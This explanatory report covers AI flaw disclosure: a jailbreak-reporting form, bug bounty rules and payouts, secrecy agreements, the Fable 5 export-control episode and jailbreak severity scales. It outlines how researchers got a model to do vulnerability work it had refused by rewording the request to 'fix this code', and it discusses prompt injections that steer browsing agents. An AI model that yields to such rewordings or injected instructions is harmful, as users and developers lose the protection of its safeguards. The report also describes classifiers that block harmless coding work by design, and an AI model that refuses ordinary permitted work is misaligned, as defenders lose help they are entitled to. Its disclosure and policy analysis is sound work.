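FLARE-AI puts the standard report and part of the Center's job into practice. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Keeping or sending this material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, but Longpre and colleagues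 found guidance on this in only one of the 12 systems.

The other two answers determine which questions come next. The full form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The software then suggests recipients based on the answers. For a flaw in ChatGPT that criminals could exploit, it might suggest OpenAI, CERT/CC and a vulnerability database. The reporter can change the list, or download the report and send it themselves. Each report is in a standard format that the recipients' computers can read. Notifying a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

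The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations between June and August 2025 while developing the form. They included 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI companies, and staff from bounty platforms, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. These researchers wanted few questions, while the people who receive reports wanted many details, so the team used conditional questions as a compromise. Some researchers also warned that people might flood the system with near-copies of the same jailbreak.

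The consultation gave likely users a say in the form's design, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026, and Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

Its link to CERT/CC may turn out to be the most useful part. Carnegie Mellon University says specialists there will review reports that reach CERT/CC's platform and contact the affected companies when warranted. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices. Their review supplies some of the human judgement that the proposed Center would have provided, though CERT/CC can't force a developer to act. Their ability to issue CVE numbers also matters because OpenAI can issue them for its own products but doesn't do so for jailbreaks.

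Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that sending details of an unfixed flaw to many organizations is itself a risk. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports that an attacker could steal, but every recipient still has a copy. It is therefore designed to send full technical details to developers and only information suitable for the public to incident databases.

### What the bounties pay for

Bug bounties give researchers a reason to report, and their rules show which flaws a company is willing to pay for.

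| Programme | What it pays for | Highest announced reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software | $172,000, including bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Mainly attacks on agents, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get answers to dangerous biology questions | $50,000 |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Similar jailbreaks of Anthropic's models | $35,000 |
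| Google AI bounty | Attacks such as prompt injection and model theft, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 |

(The figures for Anthropic and Google come from the Effective Altruism Forum post.)

OpenAI (2026) announced its safety bounty in March. It mostly covers attacks on agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. For example, a prompt injection might make someone's browsing agent send private data to a stranger. OpenAI also pays for reports of flaws that expose confidential information about how its models reason, or that let people get around account bans.

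Jailbreaks are outside this programme. OpenAI's examples are making a chatbot swear or repeat something a search engine could find, and few people would expect a reward for either. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. It runs separate private bounties for the most dangerous subjects.

A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify under OpenAI's programme. This makes reports easy to check, because an attack with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts. But an attacker who sent an attack with a 5% success rate to 10,000 email assistants could expect to take over about 500 of them. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the 50% threshold far too high. It also quotes programme rules that seem more flexible, under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if they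 have a high impact and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. That standard is a better test than a fixed rate, because a researcher could meet it with 10 successes in 200 attempts.

The safety bounty seems to have paid out little. The forum post counted six rewarded reports over the previous three months, with an average payment of $250, the minimum. (It dates the programme's start to July 2025, months before OpenAI announced it publicly.) The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may judge reports strictly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejected or its reasons for rejecting them.

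In November 2026 OpenAI raised its payments for security vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical vulnerability in a main product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that the $172,000 is OpenAI's example of what an exceptional finding could earn with every bonus, and that nobody has received that sum. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a way to take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

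These increases don't apply to the safety bounty, whose top reward was $7,500 when Quinn reported its launch. A researcher with the skills for either kind of work therefore has a strong financial reason to look for ordinary software bugs. Universal jailbreaks for biology are the exception. In September 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions with a single jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and turned a series of short contests into a continuing programme that researchers can apply to join at any time.

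### When the buyer keeps the secret

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* requires every participant to sign a secrecy agreement covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same clause. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, even those it has already fixed.

Under agreements like these, other people learn of a finding only if the buyer tells them, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers do so. If the buyer repairs its model, its own customers benefit without hearing about the attack. Customers of a second company with the same weakness remain exposed, which is why telling both companies did much better in the earlier worked example.

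The secrecy agreements also discourage some people from taking part. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that someone who had signed would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that the secrecy agreement was a lot to ask. The comments point to a real problem with the terms, because a company that considers a finding worthless has little reason to keep it secret. But a few forum comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away.

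0DIN buys jailbreaks of any company's models and takes submissions through a ten-field form. Its subscribers see the full prompts, so a finding reaches more than one organization. A security team with a subscription can test its own products straight away, but a small developer without one may have to wait months for the public summary, which may not contain enough detail to reproduce the attack.

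Companies reply that secrecy protects users while engineers work on a fix. OpenAI gives this reason in its policy on security vulnerabilities. It asks finders to keep the details private until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and then agrees a publication date with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also accept this reason. It is especially strong for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, since nobody can take them back once a criminal has them.

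But this reason supports a temporary embargo, and the biology agreements have no stated end. OpenAI could argue that developers usually block a jailbreak without removing its cause, so there may never be a safe date to publish the exact prompt. That is a good reason to withhold the prompt from the public, but not from another developer whose model it also breaks. It also doesn't justify concealing how many universal jailbreaks people have found or how long the repairs took. OpenAI doesn't even say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000.

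Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Eventually, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, notify all affected developers at once and publish statistics on repairs. These arrangements would preserve most of the protection that secrecy gives users, if the clearinghouse and the other developers could keep the prompts secret.

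### What defenders tell one another

Some developers already have a private channel for sharing attacks. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning among the vulnerabilities covered. A jailbreak that one company buys through a secret bounty could therefore reach its competitors without the researcher telling them.

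How often this happens isn't public. The agreement is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, so a company can stay silent about an attack if sharing it would be embarrassing or give up an advantage. A company also has some reason to share, because its own models may be vulnerable to attacks others have found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge members to use the channel heavily and report publicly on how much they use it. Even a yearly count of shared jailbreaks would help outsiders judge whether the secret bounties protect anyone besides the companies that pay for them.

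The Forum is also limited by its membership. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). That leaves out SpaceXAI, France's Mistral, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and the many smaller companies that adapt open-weight models. Even if the six members shared everything with one another, these companies might not learn of an attack that transfers from a member's model to one of theirs.

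This kind of sharing also differs from reporting an incident to the authorities. In slides on NIST's website, the Forum describes incident reporting as usually a one-way process in which companies tell a regulator, within a set period, about something that has already gone wrong. Members can share a jailbreak with each other before anyone has used it to do harm. This is faster, but it doesn't by itself inform governments or the public.

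Public collections reach more people. MITRE ATLAS documents the tactics that attackers use against AI systems and ways to counter them, and it accepts reports about any company's products. The AI Incident Database gathers publicly reported harms, and the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions on security, ethics and performance. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also tracks incidents and the hazards that might lead to them. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum can use these collections to learn which kinds of attack to test for.

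Public databases of AI failures are much less useful for finding a particular unpublished attack. Many entries begin with harm that somebody noticed, and jailbreaks often cause no visible harm. This could help explain why Apruzzese and colleagues found so few adversarial attacks in one such database. A public entry also can't safely include a working prompt, so a developer may learn that an attack exists but be unable to reproduce it.

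### The legal risk of testing

Researchers take a legal risk by testing an AI system, even before they find a flaw to report. Many companies' terms of service prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read strictly, could include much of the work of testing a model. Cohen and Sherrets argue in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that such terms can deter researchers from looking for serious vulnerabilities. Their employer, HackerOne, runs bounty programmes for other companies and has a commercial interest in more of this work, but many of the academics who worked with Longpre make the same complaint.

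A company can stop unwanted research without suing anyone, by closing the researcher's account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that developers discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. A ban matters less to a criminal with dozens of accounts or a stolen key than to an academic who works under their own name. The threat of a ban may therefore do more to deter people who would report a flaw than people who would exploit it.

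Supporters of AI red-teaming also sought protection under US copyright law. The law forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but allows exemptions for some kinds of research. Researchers who test ordinary software for security vulnerabilities already have one. HackerOne and others supported a similar exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it.

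The refusal did not make red-teaming illegal. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, came mainly from companies' terms and control over their services, not from the ban on bypassing digital locks. An exemption would therefore have done little for someone who tests a hosted chatbot by typing prompts into it. The Office reconsiders exemptions every three years, so supporters can try again in the round that ends in 2027.

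Criminal law is a separate risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear whether the policy covers getting a chatbot to give biased or dangerous answers, which needn't involve breaking into anything. HackerOne has urged the department to extend the policy explicitly to AI research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

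In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which gives researchers clear authorization to test an organization's AI systems in good faith. It protects researchers only if the organization adopts it. HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security work shows what the limits of good faith might be. It excludes research done for extortion, and HackerOne advises people to ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed. The extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties from two victims would not have been protected under that rule.

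The main gap for jailbreaks is in what safe harbour promises cover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a company's safe harbour may not clearly apply to jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme. The promise also covers only the company that makes it. A researcher who has Anthropic's permission to test Claude also needs permission from Google or SpaceXAI to check whether a jailbreak works on that company's models before warning it.

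## How serious a jailbreak is: the Fable 5 suspension and the severity scale

In June 2026 a private report about one jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The people involved disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and had no common scale for judging its severity. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale. It matters to anyone who finds an attack, partly because keeping a jailbreak confidential lowers its score.

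### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

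Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies had called by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At about 5.30 p.m. the government sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off that night.

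On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What each side said

Most of the government's case reached the public through unnamed officials. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Officials also said they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of dismissing the problem when it could have fixed it or paused access. The Anthropic source said the government gave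 no details of the threat when it called. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were vague.

Amazon did not confirm that it had tested Fable 5. It told reporters only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which suggests that officials approached Amazon, whereas Axios reports that Amazon called them. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) adds that it is unclear why Amazon ran the tests or when it first contacted Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Amazon gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond before going to the government, as coordinated disclosure would require.

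Anthropic said at the time that the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a "narrow potential jailbreak", in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). When it then tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

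Anthropic also showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked the models to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

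Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris is clearly an expert, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Most of the signatories therefore had to rely on her description or Anthropic's. She also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that someone could turn the test scripts into code demonstrating an attack. A rewording that gets a model to do what it has just refused is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the result is useful to defenders.

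Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities may be easier to find than ones nobody has noticed, so weaker models could match Fable 5 on this material and still do worse on harder code. A better test would use the same request on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes comparing models only on the vulnerabilities in the report. The open letter doesn't settle this either. It argues that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, while Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model.

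Pliny had separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic disputes. CyberScoop reports that a claim by a second, unnamed researcher also alarmed officials. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. Anthropic doesn't consider extracting the system prompt a security risk, because it publishes its system prompts.

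### Blocking the technique

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if "fix" means blocking the technique, but the classifier does make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that just asking Fable 5 about research on jailbreaks triggered a classifier.

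Anthropic does not say how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the classifier's benefit. That benefit is also hard to see, because Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, and Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore protects the public only if the technique would also have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 is better.

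Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only this "safety margin" and not the dangerous requests beyond it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber also says the Center verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim that it did.

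### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers can't eliminate all jailbreaks, so they have to judge how serious each one is. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show that a successful prompt is easy to find or gives an attacker anything valuable.

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for making that judgement, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0, or "informational", to CJS-4, or "critical", and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

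| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (*G*) | The output speeds up even expert hackers | Existing tools offer the same help |
| Breadth (*B*) | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization (*W*) | The model does most of the work | The user needs skill at prompting and many attempts |
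| Discoverability (*D*) | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak might therefore help an expert hacker greatly but be very awkward to use. Capability gain is also lower if many of the outputs are wrong, because the attacker must then know enough to pick out the good ones.

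If *G* = 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise reviewers add the scores,

*S* = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*,

and the sum determines the initial level. They may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a particularly dangerous output, the lack of any fix in the near future, and a combination with other unfixed jailbreaks that makes each one worse. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safeguards for many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

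If Anthropic's tests tell the whole story, Amazon's technique had no capability gain and would also be CJS-0. Anthropic thus helped to write a scale on which the jailbreak that had cost it nearly three weeks of business would probably count as merely informational. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, and Amazon is one of the partners drafting the scale. But the rule against lowering a level does little to restrain a developer who wants a low score, because the developer can argue at the outset that the capability gain is zero. Resilient Cyber suggests that an independent organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, should look after the scale. (The article's author is a founding member of OWASP's own project to score AI vulnerabilities.)

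### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a tool that many Java programs use to log their activity. When it came to light in December 2021, NIST gave it a CVSS score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this vulnerability, and scores the jailbreak at different dates.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have a large capability gain. If the technique works on nothing else, its breadth is zero. Reviewers could still raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to do so. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has zero capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is easy to use and widely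 known.

The model does the same thing in both years, and only the alternatives have changed. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and developers should rescore old jailbreaks as tools improve. The rule against lowering a score can apply only within one assessment, or the Log4Shell score couldn't fall.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools can also make a dangerous situation look mild. If a powerful open-weight model with no safeguards appeared, the capability gain from many jailbreaks of commercial models would drop to zero, even though attackers would be better equipped. A low level means only that a particular jailbreak adds little to what attackers already have, and they may still be able to do serious harm.

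### When keeping a secret lowers the score

A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The case for this rule is that a developer should work first on the attacks people can use now. If two jailbreaks are equally powerful, but one is on a criminal forum and the other is known only to a researcher and the developer, engineers who can fix only one immediately should fix the one on the forum. The lower score for the confidential jailbreak also reflects that the researcher has reduced the danger by not sharing it more widely.

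But attackers may find the same jailbreak independently, as sometimes happens with vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and the researcher's silence doesn't make that less likely.

Amazon's technique shows how the rule could go wrong. Its main step was a three-word request that any programmer might type, and as far as anyone knows, the technique was confidential when the government acted. Anthropic's draft gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's technique seems to meet both conditions, so its score depends on which rule the reviewer applies. The government had assumed that adversaries could find whatever American researchers had found, while a reviewer who gave the technique zero would be assuming that no adversary had found it. Neither assumption replaces an estimate of how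 hard the technique is to find.

Researchers can roughly measure that difficulty. Gleave's non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200 by this method. A confidential jailbreak that costs $58 to find again deserves a much quicker response than one that costs $14,200, but both could score zero for discoverability.

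These prices apply to universal jailbreaks and one set of techniques, so they don't show what a narrower bypass like Amazon's would cost to find. A search of this kind would still be a better basis for the score than the fact that the finder has kept quiet. Reviewers could report separate figures for how many people have the technique now and how hard it would be for someone else to find. The first figure would help the developer decide what to do immediately, and the second would help it decide how long the fix can safely wait.

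The rule could also affect researchers' pay. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs its open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne and uses the scale to assess the reports. If rewards rose with the total score, a researcher who kept a finding confidential would earn less than one whose method had leaked. Anthropic could avoid this by leaving discoverability out when it sets rewards and using it only to decide what to fix first.

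Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock, and says it will start on preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Someone who reports a dangerous jailbreak before anyone has used it therefore gets little from this promise.

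### Lessons from software scores

CVSS and the CJS scale both reduce a complicated judgement to a short label, but they measure different things. Log4Shell's CVSS score of 10 out of 10 reflects what an attacker could do to a computer running the vulnerable software, and better scanners don't change it. A CJS level reflects how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools.

CVSS also shows the risk of relying too heavily on one number. Resilient Cyber explains that many US agencies and companies used the basic CVSS score to set repair deadlines, although it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or whether the affected computer is exposed to attackers. Another system, EPSS, now estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a procedure that considers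 more factors.

Discoverability is meant to include some of this information from the start. But EPSS draws on records of real attacks, whereas confidentiality shows only what one finder has done. A developer could come closer to EPSS by searching its logs for signs that other people are using the reported technique.

The CJS axes also leave out where a model is deployed and how many developers' models a jailbreak works on. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older score that gives 40% of its weight to the share of developers and models affected and has no term for discoverability. A jailbreak that works on one of five developers' models gets 0.5 points out of 10 for its spread across developers, and one that works on all five gets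 2.5. Knowing the spread would help a coordinator decide whom to warn, while Anthropic's scale is more useful to a single developer deciding what to repair.

### What finders may learn from the episode

The usual advice to tell the developer first still holds, unless attackers are already causing serious harm. In the Fable 5 case, officials couldn't repair the model themselves, and their restrictions also took it away from people who were using it to defend software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even established testers find that developers dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act. Someone whose reports have been ignored might conclude that calling the government works, since Anthropic had a new classifier less than three weeks after the government intervened.

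A finder should also run the same test on weaker models, since much of the dispute was about what those models could do. A report that included this comparison and tried the technique on harder problems would have given officials much more evidence. It would also help if both sides agreed on an independent reviewer beforehand, because people will find reasons to distrust a reviewer picked by one side, however sound the analysis. Kahn relays an Axios report that an official regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and resented Anthropic's choice of her.

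Some white hats may become more reluctant to report anything, for fear that a small finding will shut down a product that defenders need. Developers may also become less willing to share such findings with the government. Anthropic, however, has publicly committed to notifying officials of significant jailbreaks and letting them test the new safeguards. One unusual case can't show which effect will be stronger. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that decisions to restrict models should follow a transparent process with clear rules and consistent standards. Such rules would also help people who find jailbreaks predict what a report might lead to.

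### A newer draft and a government clearinghouse

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. OpenAI is a member of the Forum, though Techzine had noted that it was not among the partners named on Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reviewers score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical.

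Capability gain is still the most important score, but the Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero on it can still be harmful, and that the company should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings. This is an improvement on the label "informational", which could encourage a developer to do nothing. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so the framework is not yet an industry standard. Techzine doubts that Chinese developers will ever follow an American scale.

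The US government has meanwhile opened a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June, ten days before the export controls, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. According to the law firm Steptoe, its members are the heads of the Treasury, the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and the National Cyber Director. They are to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm findings and get patches to those who need them. The White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive reports, but gave no figures.

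Anthropic has promised to take part. If Fable 5 or Mythos 5 finds a new vulnerability in a program like Log4j, Gold Eagle could help get it fixed. But companies may hesitate to send it their most valuable findings, because the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence and might want to use a vulnerability before anyone patches it. The order covers flaws in software, not ways past a model's safeguards, so Gold Eagle is not the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models would probably do better to contact CERT/CC, which has already published notices about such attacks.
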